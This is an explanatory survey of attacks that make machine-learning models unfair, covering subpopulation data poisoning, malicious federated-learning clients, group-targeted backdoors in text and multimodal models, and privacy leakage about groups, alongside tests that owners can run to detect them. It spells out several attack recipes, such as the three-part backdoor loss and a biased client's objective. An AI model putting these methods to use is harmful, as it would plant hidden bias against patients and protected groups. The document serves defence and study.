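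*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) automates a version of this check. Ordinary filters look for records that are unusual for their label, so they can miss a poisoned record that is unusual only for its combination of label and group. The method searches each combination separately for suspicious records, retrains the model without them, and keeps the removal that gives the best accuracy and fairness on clean validation data.

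Xu and colleagues tested their defence on the Adult dataset, with poisoned records labelled as men and an attack budget of 10 per cent. The gap in true positive rates between men and women was 0.196 without the defence and 0.048 with it, close to the 0.037 measured without an attack. A well-known general filter reduced the gap almost as far, to 0.063, but its accuracy was only 77.3 per cent, compared with 80.8 per cent for their defence. On the COMPAS dataset, the same attack hardly changed fairness, and the defence mainly restored accuracy. They tested only linear models, and their method depends on having validation data that the attacker hasn't touched.

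### Fairness tests on trusted data

The last check compares error rates by group on records that the owner collected and labelled separately. Of the four checks, only this one measures the harm directly, so it can detect poisoning even when the poisoned records look entirely normal. The models trained on biased stories were tested on questions that did not include enough information to answer them. The right answer was always "unknown", but a biased model named the stereotyped group instead.

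Setting aside part of the training data for testing is not enough. In the example, a random fifth of the poisoned dataset would contain about 30 records from the smallest cell, about 20 of them the attacker's. A model that had learned from the attacker's records would score well on them.

The trusted set also needs enough people from small cells. With one error in 10 records, the 95 per cent interval for the error rate runs from about 2 to 40 per cent, so a serious attack could go unnoticed. With 20 errors in 200 records, it runs from about 7 to 15 per cent. An owner will usually have to collect extra records from the smallest cells, since a random sample of 200 people from the example's population would include about one person from such a cell.

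Even a large trusted set can miss harm to a group that its records don't identify, and it won't reveal a backdoor unless some of the test records happen to contain the trigger. If the people who label the trusted records also hold the same prejudice that the poisoned data teaches the model, the resulting errors will count as correct answers.

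## Finding the subgroups that can be harmed without notice

Subpopulation poisoning raises errors for one chosen subgroup and barely changes them for the rest of the population. The subgroup can be a protected group, as in fairness poisoning, or any other set of similar people or inputs, such as unmarried clerical workers or blurred photographs.

Suppose a slice contains 2 per cent of a system's users, and an attack raises the slice's error rate by 40 percentage points. The overall error rate rises by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points. If the usual error rate is 10 per cent, a test on 5,000 random users has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the owner could easily mistake the rise for chance variation. But among the 100 or so test users who belong to the slice, errors rise from about 10 to about 50, and anyone who counted them separately would notice.

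### How the attack works

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced the attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. They assume an attacker who can add training records but cannot see the real training data or the finished model's parameters. The attacker has a separate set of similar data and, in most of the experiments, knows the model's design.

The attacker can define a subgroup by recorded attributes, such as a combination of education, race and sex. Alternatively, the attacker can train a model on data similar to the target model's training data and cluster inputs by their internal representations, the lists of numbers a network computes for each input on the way to an answer. A cluster may have no obvious name, but the model already treats its members alike. The attacker then adds mislabeled records that resemble the chosen subgroup to the target model's training data.

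The next table shows the worst-hit cluster in each of four datasets when the attacker added about as many records as the cluster already had. The last column gives the extra error outside the cluster, averaged over the five worst-hit clusters.

| Data and task | Records added (approximate) | Extra error in the slice (points) | Extra error elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace photographs, predicting sex | 29 | 50.0 | 2.9 |
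| CIFAR-10 pictures, naming the object | 126 or 144 (the paper gives both) | 73.8 | 1.3 |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 129 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Adult census records, high or low income | 48 | 37.5 | 1.4 |

Slices defined by attributes were usually harder to attack. On the census data, accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent when the attacker added twice as many records as the slice contained. In the face data, accuracy for people over 60 in a group that included Latino and Middle Eastern people fell from 100 to 60 per cent. The largest fall was exactly 40 points at all three attack sizes, which suggests that this slice had very few test photographs.

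Attacks on clusters depend on how well the attacker can imitate the model. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network, the attack raised error in the worst-hit slice by only about 16 points, compared with 74 before.

They also proved that no automatic defence can fully protect a model that decides each slice's label only from that slice's own records, because an attacker who supplies most of those records decides the label. Real models, however, share information between slices, and none of the attacked slices fell to zero accuracy. The proof also doesn't cover defences that use human judgement, such as a carefully labelled test set that includes the slice.

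### Why some slices are easier to harm

Neither a subgroup's size nor its existing error rate turned out to be a reliable guide to how easily it can be poisoned. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) measured how many poisoned records an attacker needed to make a linear model misclassify half of a subgroup. Across 12,317 subgroups of synthetic data and 2,736 subgroups of the Adult data, that number was not strongly correlated with the subgroup's size or with the model's accuracy on it before the attack.

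A better predictor was how much worse a model had to fit the clean data in order to get the slice wrong. To measure this, Rose and colleagues looked for the model that best fitted the clean data while getting at least half of the slice wrong, and compared its fit with that of the normal model. If the difference was small, the attacker needed few poisoned records and could harm the slice with little effect on anyone else. A slice surrounded by similar people with the same label was harder to attack, because moving the decision boundary past it would also misclassify those people.

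This explanation held on both kinds of data, although the attacks used the same deliberately wrong models as their targets, which may account for part of the correlation. The explanation is also hard to turn into a simple description of who is at risk. Among female clerical workers in the Adult data, attacking those recorded as "Not In Family" took poisoned records equal to 7 per cent of the training set, while attacking those recorded as "Unmarried" took only 2 per cent. The two subgroups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

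In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) report 1,626 poisoning experiments in which larger models were usually more vulnerable. They changed the labels on census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. When they flipped two-thirds of a group's labels, the damage to the largest model was greater than the damage to the smallest by 89 per cent on the census records, 45 per cent on the comments and 22 per cent on the photographs. When they flipped half, the difference disappeared on the photographs.

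Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. On 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhists, the attack lowered the smallest language model's accuracy by 2 points and a larger one's by 82. The smallest groups lost only 4 points on average in the comments and 9 in the photographs, so here small groups were harder to poison. But Gupta and colleagues changed a fixed share of each group's labels, while Rose and colleagues counted poisoned records against the whole dataset, so the two results on group size don't directly conflict. The models were tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue in today's largest ones.

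Studies from 2025 tested whether harm stays within a group when the model can tell its members apart from everyone else. They simulated biased labelling rather than an attack, but changed labels in the same way an attacker would. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) mislabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where a classifier separated the groups with an AUC below 0.9.

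Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue on mammograms. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly. In one group, they relabelled as not dense 30 per cent of the patients in the lower of the two categories that counted as dense. When that group was the Fujifilm scans, which made up 2.7 per cent of the data, its true positive rate fell from 0.923 to 0.750, while the rates for the other two groups fell by less than 0.01. When they did the same to a random third of the images, which a network could not distinguish from the rest, no group's rate fell by more than 0.01.

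This fits the explanation from linear models, since a model can give a distinguishable group different answers without changing its answers for others. The researchers got those figures after setting the models' decision thresholds with correct labels. When they mislabelled the largest group and also set the threshold with mislabelled data, that group's true positive rate was 0.518, compared with 0.898 when they set the threshold with correct labels. An owner therefore has to protect the labels used for setting thresholds as well as those used for training.

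A model's high confidence does not show that it is safe from attack either. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked individual pictures instead of slices. In one test, the model's average confidence was over 99 per cent on two sets of pictures, yet attacks succeeded 47 per cent of the time on one set and 91 per cent on the other. Throughout training, the model had been more consistently correct about the set that was harder to attack. This measure of consistency failed on a second dataset with only 500 training pictures per class, so it may be least useful for small groups.

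### Missed pneumonia in chest X-rays

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) targeted label changes at patients of a particular sex or age. They trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in RSNA, a public dataset of 26,684 chest X-rays. For one group at a time, they changed 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the positive labels to "no finding". They repeated this for 17 groups: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations. The test labels stayed correct.

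Their main measure was the miss rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model classed as not having it. They call an attack undetectable if it makes the model worse for the group without affecting overall performance, but a hospital could still detect the harm by checking the group's miss rate. With 75 per cent of the labels changed, the miss rate rose significantly for women and for patients aged 0 to 20, while overall performance did not change significantly. Neither group's AUC changed significantly either, so a hospital that monitored only AUC could overlook the attack even if it calculated AUC separately for each group.

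Comparing groups at a single moment could also fail to reveal the harm. The youngest patients' miss rate was 4 points below the overall rate when half their labels were changed, and 5 points above it when 75 per cent were changed. Somewhere in between, the two rates would be equal and the model would look fair. The hospital should therefore compare each group's miss rate with its own earlier rate.

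To rank the groups, Kulkarni and colleagues took the difference between the group's miss rate and the overall one at each rate r of changed labels. They fitted the curve

1 / (1 + e^(−a − νr))

to these differences and called the slope ν the group's vulnerability. A positive value means that the group gets worse relative to everyone as the attack grows. The table gives the scores on RSNA and on two external datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC.

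| Targeted group | RSNA | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Male | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Aged 0–20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Aged 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Aged 40–60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Aged 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

Kulkarni and colleagues left patients over 80 out of the comparison because the test set had only 50 images of them. Among the combined groups, males aged 0 to 20 had the highest score (3.16) and females of that age the lowest (−0.18).

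The result for age is firmer than the one for sex. With two other network designs, the youngest patients still had the highest score and those aged 40 to 60 the lowest, but males scored higher than females. The score also doesn't measure how many patients the model would miss. Kulkarni and colleagues tried two other scores, and both rose sharply as groups got smaller. The score they chose did not, so we can't tell from this study whether small groups are more vulnerable.

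The bias carried over to the other hospitals' X-rays for both sexes and for adults. It did not carry over for patients aged 0 to 20, but the external datasets contain no children. An external test would therefore have given false reassurance about the age group with the highest score.

This evidence comes from benchmarks, and the study describes no real attack. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical case in which a radiology system misses early lung cancers mainly in certain demographic groups, and nobody investigates for years because the errors resemble known health disparities.

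### How much harm could go unnoticed

A system's owner can calculate in advance how much harm their monitoring would miss. They start by listing the subgroups for which errors would be serious. The list should include protected groups and their combinations, and any group whose records come mostly from one supplier. The owner can add clusters from the model's internal representation, after someone has looked at examples to see what each cluster's members share. Groups that a simple classifier can recognise from that representation deserve priority, because harm to them is less likely to affect anyone else.

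For each slice, the owner then works out the smallest harm that the test data could reveal. Only patients who have pneumonia can contribute to a miss rate, so the number of these patients matters more than the total. If p₀ is the usual miss rate and p₁ the raised one, the number needed is about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.458 = 1.043. Dividing by 0.10 and squaring gives 109 patients with pneumonia. If one X-ray in five shows pneumonia, the slice needs about 545 X-rays.

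The next table applies the method to the RSNA test set. The image counts are real, but the usual miss rate of 20 per cent and the one-in-five share with pneumonia are assumptions. The last column comes from an exact binomial calculation for the two smallest groups, where the formula is too optimistic.

| Slice | Test images | With pneumonia | Smallest detectable rise in miss rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
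| Everyone | 5,520 | 1,104 | 3 |
| Female | 2,271 | 454 | 5 |
| Female, aged 40–60 | 971 | 194 | 7 |
| Aged 0–20 | 415 | 83 | 12 |
| Female, aged 0–20 | 137 | 27 | 23 |
| Over 80 | 50 | 10 | 38 |

The owner should compare the last column with the largest rise they would accept before acting. If that limit is 10 points, the test set has enough X-rays of women as a whole, but it needs about 400 more of girls and young women and about 500 more of patients over 80.

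These numbers are minimums. The formula treats the usual miss rate as known. If that rate is estimated from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 230 patients with pneumonia instead of 109. Checking many slices also produces false alarms. With 17 independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 58 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent limit by 17 keeps the overall chance near 5 per cent, but raises the number of patients needed from 109 to about 220. An owner with little data may prefer to keep the 5 per cent limit for each check and use new cases to retest any slice that sets off an alarm.

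Some slices are too rare for the owner to collect enough cases quickly. Pooling several months of results helps, but patients may be harmed in the meantime. The owner can also inspect the training labels. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) train models on part of the data and compare their confident predictions with the labels on the rest. If the two disagree much more often in one group, a person needs to check its labels. The method needs no correct labels to start with, but the model's mistakes can look like labelling mistakes. If an attacker has changed most of a group's labels, the models will probably learn the wrong ones, and the comparison will show little disagreement.

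## Checking models trained by or with other parties

Many organisations can't inspect the records used to train their models, because they train jointly with partners who keep their data private, or because they download a finished model and adapt it. An outsider can then make the model unfair by tampering with the training itself as well as by poisoning data. The evidence for this also comes from experiments on research datasets.

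### How a client can add bias in federated learning

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to each participating organisation or device, called a client. The client trains it further on its own data and returns an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, changes the model accordingly and starts another round. The standard rule, FedAvg, takes a weighted average:

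new model = old model + Σ (nₖ / n) × Δₖ

Here Δₖ is client k's update, nₖ is its number of records and n is the total. The server has no access to the records, so a client can secretly train for a different goal.

Robust aggregation rules are meant to limit the damage, for example by taking the median of each parameter or discarding updates that lie far from the rest. They work best against updates that would ruin the model, because those look unusual. Rance and Svoboda (2023), in *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning*, showed that one malicious client among 3, 10 or 30 could create large differences in accuracy between parts of the data.

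*EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) makes such an attack harder to notice. The malicious client first trains the model normally, then makes it worse for one group, mainly by changing neurons that contribute little to correct answers for the other group. A penalty keeps the final update close to the normal one.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the attack widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.23 to 0.41, while accuracy fell from 91 to 88 per cent. The paper gives the share of malicious clients as 10 per cent in one place and 30 per cent in another. Under FairFed and FedFB, two methods designed to reduce gaps between groups, the attack still produced a gap of 0.31, wider than in the ordinary model with no attack. Four robust aggregation rules also failed to stop the attack. One of them, Krum, rejected some malicious updates but still left a gap above 0.3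 in most cases.

### What a 90 per cent increase in bias means

The attack by Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, is simpler. An honest client trains to minimise its prediction loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The malicious client minimises

prediction loss − λ × gap between groups

where λ sets how much the gap matters. Its update still helps the model predict well, so a server that looks only for damage to accuracy may accept it.

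Kasyap and colleagues report that a single malicious client increased bias by up to 90 per cent. In that case, the demographic parity difference rose from 0.001 to 0.010. They divided the rise by the value after the attack (0.009/0.010). The usual calculation divides by the value before the attack and would give 900 per cent. Either percentage makes an increase of less than one percentage point sound dramatic.

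Their results on the Adult census data are more informative. The next table gives the demographic parity difference with ten clients for all seven aggregation rules they tested.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 |
| Krum | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.389 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.353 | 0.384 | 0.390 |
| Median | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.425 |
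| Trimmed mean | 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.432 |
| FairFed | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.498 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.084 |

FairFed did no better than plain averaging. It adjusts weights according to differences between clients' fairness scores, and here the clients had similar data. FairTrade, which makes each client balance fairness against accuracy during training, kept the gap far smaller than any other rule did, although one attacker more than doubled the gap.

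Accuracy in these tests stayed between 67 and 73 per cent. Predicting a low income for everybody would be right about 75 per cent of the time on this dataset, so these models were weak to begin with, unless the paper averages accuracy over the two classes. When the researchers divided the data between clients by an attribute instead of at random, two attackers pushed the FedAvg gap to 0.986, but accuracy dropped from 72 to 50 per cent, which any owner would notice.

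Kasyap and colleagues also ran EAB-FL on Adult. With FedAvg and one malicious client, it left the demographic parity difference at 0.371, the same as with no attack. Meerza and Liu had reported a large increase on the same dataset when about a fifth of clients were malicious. EAB-FL may therefore need more than one malicious client in ten to have an effect.

### Fairis

An aggregation rule from August 2026 reduces a client's influence as its bias grows. In *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026), each client reports a score Fₖ between 0 and 1, the gap in true positive rates that its own model shows on its own data. The server then sets

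weight of client k = (η − Fₖ) / Σⱼ (η − Fⱼ)

where η is a number slightly above 1. Suppose three clients report gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and η is 1.01. The numerators are 0.91, 0.91 and 0.31, so the most biased client gets 15 per cent of the weight instead of a third. The server also shrinks any update larger than a fixed limit C. Otherwise, a client with a small weight could compensate by sending a huge update. With the limit, it can move the model by at most its weight times C in each round.

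Trivedi and colleagues proved three properties of the rule and checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean. A client's weight always falls when its reported gap rises and the others' gaps stay the same. Every client keeps some weight, so the rule never completely excludes the people in its data. A client with any gap also gets less weight than it would with none. Under FairFed, by contrast, a biased client can protect its weight by matching the average gap. On a German credit dataset, however, this raised the attacker's weight only from 0.342 to 0.349, and the attacker had to give up about four-fifths of the bias it could otherwise have achieved.

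The threat model assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the clients, that the server follows the rule, and that every client, including the attacker, reports its gap honestly. The last assumption is hard to accept, since someone who trains a biased model on purpose can presumably lie about it. In the example, an attacker who reported 0 instead of 0.7 would get 36 per cent of the weight, more than either honest client. Authenticating the report would prove who sent it but not that the number was right.

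Fairness reports can also mislead when every party is honest. Suppose one bank's model approves all its creditworthy applicants, 99 from group A and one from group B, while another bank's model refuses all of its own, one from A and 99 from B. Each bank reports no gap in approval rates between the groups, but together they approve 99 per cent of creditworthy applicants from A and 1 per cent from B.

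In tests with three clients on Taiwanese credit card data, Fairis cut the attacker's weight from 33 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent for two attacks that lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model by less than four points. On the Adult dataset, the attacker still had about 34 per cent of the weight in the three weaker attacks, slightly more than an equal share, because the honest clients' models were even more biased. Reducing the attacker's weight didn't guarantee a fair result, as honest clients' gaps on the Taiwanese data stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every rule. Trivedi and colleagues did not test FairTrade, which they call the strongest published baseline for this threat.

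### Backdoors that harm one group

A downloaded model can contain a backdoor that its supplier trained into it. An ordinary backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present, while a fairness backdoor does so only for members of one group. In the next table, y is the correct answer and a is the attacker's chosen answer.

| Input | Ordinary backdoor | Fairness backdoor |
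|---|---|---|
| No trigger, anyone | y | y |
| Trigger, target group | a | a |
| Trigger, everyone else | a | y |

Write f for the model, x for an input and x + t for the same input with the trigger. To create a fairness backdoor, the attacker trains the model to minimise the sum of three losses:

- loss(f(x), y) for everyone
- loss(f(x + t), a) for the target group
- loss(f(x + t), y) for everyone else

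A clean test contains no triggers, so it measures only the behaviour that the first loss trains, which is correct answers for both groups. Collecting more clean test data doesn't help. The attack that Cerreta and Costa call a backdoor works differently and doesn't require tampering with the model.

Earlier fairness backdoors targeted text models and federated learning. *Beyond Detection* (2023) used rare words as triggers, placing them near words naming a minority group in data for detecting abusive language. Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, taught models to label film reviews as negative when they praised a strong male actor. Furth, Khreishah and colleagues (2025), in *Unfair Trojan*, reported that a backdoor in a federated model could increase demographic parity differences by up to 30 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

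In *BadFair*, Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) attacked a classifier of toxic comments so that it would pass toxic comments about Jewish people when they contained a trigger. When they added the trigger only to training comments about this group, the model learned to react to it in every comment. They also had to include comments about other groups that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. The attacked model's accuracy gap between groups was 3.2 points on comments without the trigger, compared with 2.7 for an untampered model, and 45.5 points on comments with it.

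Standard backdoor detectors performed poorly against this attack. They search for a pattern that pushes inputs in general towards one answer, but this trigger works on only one group. Xue and colleagues tested two detectors on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, and they classified 54 and 58 per cent of the models correctly, compared with at least 94 per cent for ordinary backdoors. A version that searched each group separately classified 14 of 20 models correctly, too few to rule out chance.

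### A backdoor that survived further training

Owners usually train a downloaded model further on their own data, which can remove a backdoor. In *Anchoring Bias*, Luo and Shu (2026) designed a backdoor to survive this further training in multimodal models, which take both images and text. Their attacker controls all training before release and can guess what kind of data the owner will use. The attacker repeatedly trains the model on similar tasks and adjusts the trigger so that it still works afterwards. The trigger combines a pattern across the whole image with extra words in the question.

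One test used photographs of skin lesions, with women as the target group and melanoma as the diagnosis the attacker wanted the model to give. On images with the trigger, the accuracy gap between women and men was 49 points at release and 28 to 33 points after two further rounds of training, depending on the training method. With one method, the final model correctly classified about 62 per cent of triggered images of women and 93 per cent of those of men. On images without the trigger, its accuracy was about 96 per cent and the gap was 0.6 points. Two older fairness backdoors produced larger gaps at first, but these fell to between 6 and 10 points.

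The backdoored model was imperfectly disguised at release. Its clean accuracy was 8 points higher for women than for men. A group test would have shown this gap, although it favoured the group that the attacker meant to harm. People might also be able to see the image pattern, which could change each colour value by up to 48 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Mixing old training examples into later rounds, a common way to stop models forgetting, made the backdoor stronger. The final gap was 71 points, compared with 58 to 69 for the other methods. These figures are about twice as large as the paper's main results for what seems to be the same set-up, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. In another test, removing 30 per cent of neurons cut the gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points. The trigger was also much weaker on skin images from a different patient population, where the gap was 5 to 12 points.

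### Group tests on private data

As with data poisoning, the first check is to run group tests on trusted data. This data must contain only records that no supplier or client has seen. The tests can reveal the bias from both federated attacks, but not a fairness backdoor.

The owner should set a minimum accuracy before looking at the gap, because a useless model can seem perfectly fair. In tests reported in *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an attack reduced FairFed's accuracy on the COMPAS reoffending data to 50 per cent and its gap in true positive rates to zero.

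In federated learning, the server can run the same test on each client's model instead of trusting reported scores. GuardFed does this with a small trusted dataset, which it extends with synthetic records. It also trains a reference model and checks whether each client's update points in a similar direction. When a fifth of the clients were malicious, GuardFed kept the gap on COMPAS at or below 0.055 and accuracy at about 65 per cent. The trusted data must resemble the population, since synthetic records can't represent people the original sample missed.

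### Tests under input changes

A trigger may stop working when someone rewords a text or crops, blurs or recompresses an image. If the model's answers change much more often for one group than for another after such edits, the owner should investigate. The test is most useful on inputs from actual use, since random edits to a clean test set are unlikely to produce an unknown trigger. It can raise false alarms, because a model may be less stable for a group that its training data covers poorly.

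This check will miss a trigger that still works after the edits. When Yavuz and Gursoy paraphrased short reviews containing their trigger, it still worked on about 30 to 40 per cent of them in two modern models. In an older type of network, it worked on every longer review they paraphrased. The bias also spread to words the attackers had not used in training, so testers should try synonyms of any suspicious phrase.

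### Comparison with an independently trained model

The owner can run a second model on the same inputs and count disagreements by group. This doesn't require correct labels, and it can reveal a backdoor while someone is using it. Suppose two models without backdoors disagree on 8 per cent of comments. Among 10,000 comments, that is 800 disagreements, and 50 more caused by an attacker could look like chance variation. If all 50 concern a group with only 500 comments, the increase is much easier to notice, because disagreements in that group rise from about 40 to 90.

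A disagreement between the two models doesn't show which one is wrong, so a person has to read some of the cases. The comparison also fails if both models share the bias. Two models adapted from the same downloaded model may contain the same backdoor, so the second should have a different starting model and different training data. The comparison can't detect a trigger that nobody has used yet.

### Limits on each contributor

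A federated server can cap each client's weight and the size of its updates. These limits reduce the harm from an attacker whom the other checks miss, though they don't detect the attacker. In the Fairis experiments, the size limit also shrank between 9 and 31 per cent of honest updates. Both limits are weak against an attacker who registers many clients, so the server's operator should verify who is behind each one.

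Some federated systems give more weight to clients for whom the model performs badly. *FUSE* (2026) presents a way to screen updates in such systems, but its own adaptive attack showed that the server can resist only manipulation visible in the statistics it receives.

Most robust rules also assume that honest clients are in the majority. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2026) drops this assumption for systems where each client sends a summary dataset once. The server chooses the weights that give the best results on trusted records, and this still worked when most clients were unreliable. The method needs a trusted sample matching each client's data, but the sample can be as small as 0.5 per cent of that data.

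Contributor limits can't help with a downloaded model, because a single supplier controlled all the training before release.

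## Testing what a deployed model reveals about groups

A finished model can reveal information about groups even if nobody has tampered with it. An outsider may be able to use ordinary queries to learn something about the person in a submitted photograph, or about the people whose records the developer used for training.

### Turning one classifier into another

Cerreta and Costa used a tool called BADAAS to attack a classifier of sexual images. The tool searches for an overlay, a fixed pattern of changes that the attacker applies to every photograph before submitting it. The overlay divides a picture into rectangles and alters the brightness, colour, compression or shape of each one. BADAAS starts with 32 random overlays and keeps those that best push one group's scores towards "unsafe" and the other's towards "normal". It then recombines and mutates them for up to 1,000 rounds.

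In the best run for ethnicity, the classifier labelled 211 of 250 white faces unsafe, but 31 of 250 Black faces. An attacker who read "unsafe" as "white" would have been right 86 per cent of the time. The other two ethnicity runs reached 73 and 84 per cent. Accuracy was lower, at 64 to 66 per cent, for telling men from women and people over 25 from younger people. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on all three tasks.

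Each round tests 32 overlays on 800 faces, and a full search takes about 26 million queries. The search took about five hours on one computer, apparently with a local copy of the classifier. Once the attacker has an overlay, each new photograph needs only one query.

The attacker gains little information this way. The search used thousands of faces already labelled by group, and anyone with such a collection could train their own classifier. The main benefits to the attacker are free computing and being able to blame someone else.

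### Whether the attack exploits bias

Cerreta and Costa interpret the attack as activating a bias already in the model. But their method also worked on a handwritten-digit classifier, which involves no demographic groups. With a suitable overlay, the classifier distinguished the letters A and B with 96 per cent accuracy, outputting "4" for A and "8" for B. The attack therefore needs a model that responds differently to two kinds of input, but that difference need not be unfair to anyone.

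A classifier that detects sexual images probably responds to skin tones, since bare skin is a clue to nudity. An overlay that shifts colours could make it flag images of people with light skin but not dark skin, or the reverse, even if it makes equally few errors on ordinary photographs of both groups.

In 12 runs on ethnicity, the overlays always made white faces "unsafe". Cerreta and Costa say this isn't enough to conclude that the training data were biased. The evidence may be even weaker than they suggest, because their scoring formula appears to fix in advance which group the search pushes towards "unsafe", which would make the 12 runs agree by design.

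Debiasing can fix unequal errors on ordinary photographs, such as more false alarms for one group. It may also weaken an attack that relies on a link the model learned from unbalanced training data, but it won't help much if the attack uses visual features the model needs for its proper task. An owner should therefore debias to help the people the model misclassifies, and test separately whether overlays still work.

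### Learning about people in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the data had a criminal case or a certain illness. Models tend to fit their training records better than new ones, so in the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model's loss on it falls below a threshold.

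A model may leak more about small groups because each record has more influence on how it treats the group. If a model estimates a group's loan default rate from 20 records, changing one outcome moves the estimate by 5 percentage points. With 2,000 records, it moves by 0.05 points. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for more general models, in which the trace left by one record is proportional to 1/n for a group of n records. The derivation is approximate and assumes that a group's own records mostly determine how the model treats it, for example because the groups have different features.

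Poor fit also matters, because a model that can't find a general pattern for a group may memorise individual records instead. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, measured this with decision trees on law school data. In the next table, leakage is the average of the attack's accuracy on members and on non-members, so random guessing scores 0.5. The fair model had to satisfy an equalized odds constraint on its training data.

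| Race and outcome | Share of data | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white, unfavourable | 2.3% | 0.726 | 0.745 |
| White, unfavourable | 2.7% | 0.711 | 0.818 |
| Non-white, favourable | 13.5% | 0.541 | 0.555 |
| White, favourable | 81.5% | 0.510 | 0.515 |

The two smallest subgroups leaked the most, and one of them consists of white students. Comparing only white and non-white students would have hidden this. For white students with an unfavourable outcome, the fairness constraint raised accuracy from 43 to 54 per cent on training records but only from 11 to 12 per cent on new records, so most of the apparent improvement was memorisation.

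### Inferring a missing attribute

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to infer a missing sensitive attribute. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, assume that the attacker also knows the correct output, such as whether the person has a high income. The attacker submits the record once for each possible value of the missing attribute and sees which value gives the known output. If more than one does, the attacker picks the value for which the model is most confident.

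This attack works best in groups where the attribute is strongly correlated with the model's output. An attacker can find such groups without knowing anyone's true value, by switching the attribute in many records and comparing how the model's confidence changes. Kabir and colleagues used this method to attack only the groups that looked most vulnerable.

The next table gives the attack's accuracy in per cent. The last two columns give the accuracy of guessing without the model, using other people's records. Those records match the training data statistically in one column but not in the other. The guesser also targets about a tenth of the people.

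| Data and missing attribute | Attack on everyone | Attack on about a tenth | Guess from matching data | Guess from mismatched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, marital status | 62.6 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 64.2 |
| Texas hospitals, sex | 61.0 | 62.8 | 66.8 | 49.0 |
| Adult, marital status | 70.0 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 65.2 |

Targeting clearly helped on the Census and Adult data, so average accuracy understates the risk to some groups. It is less certain that the model itself leaked the information, because on Adult a guesser with matching data did equally well without the model. Kabir and colleagues reply that real attackers rarely have such data. Adult is the more natural test, since they set the strength of the correlations in the Census and hospital data themselves.

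When they chose targets by several attributes at once, accuracy reached 87 per cent on a tenth of the Adult dataset and 100 per cent on 1 per cent of the hospital records. The perfect score should be treated with caution because one of the attributes used to choose those patients was their diagnosis on admission. If that diagnosis was related to pregnancy, it would reveal the patients' sex without the model.

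### Whether making a model fairer increases leakage

Chang and Shokri concluded that making a model fairer reduces privacy. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, found the opposite when they used existing attacks on neural networks. One of their models detected smiles in celebrity photographs and was trained on nine pictures of the majority sex for every one of the other. The table shows the results of attacks on this model, in per cent, before and after they made it fairer.

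| Attack | Original model | Fairer model | Both versions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, accuracy | 59.8 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Membership, members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Sex inferred from scores, accuracy | 56.5 | 47.5 | 75.2 |
| Sex inferred from internal features, accuracy | 83.4 | 82.9 | 87.6 |

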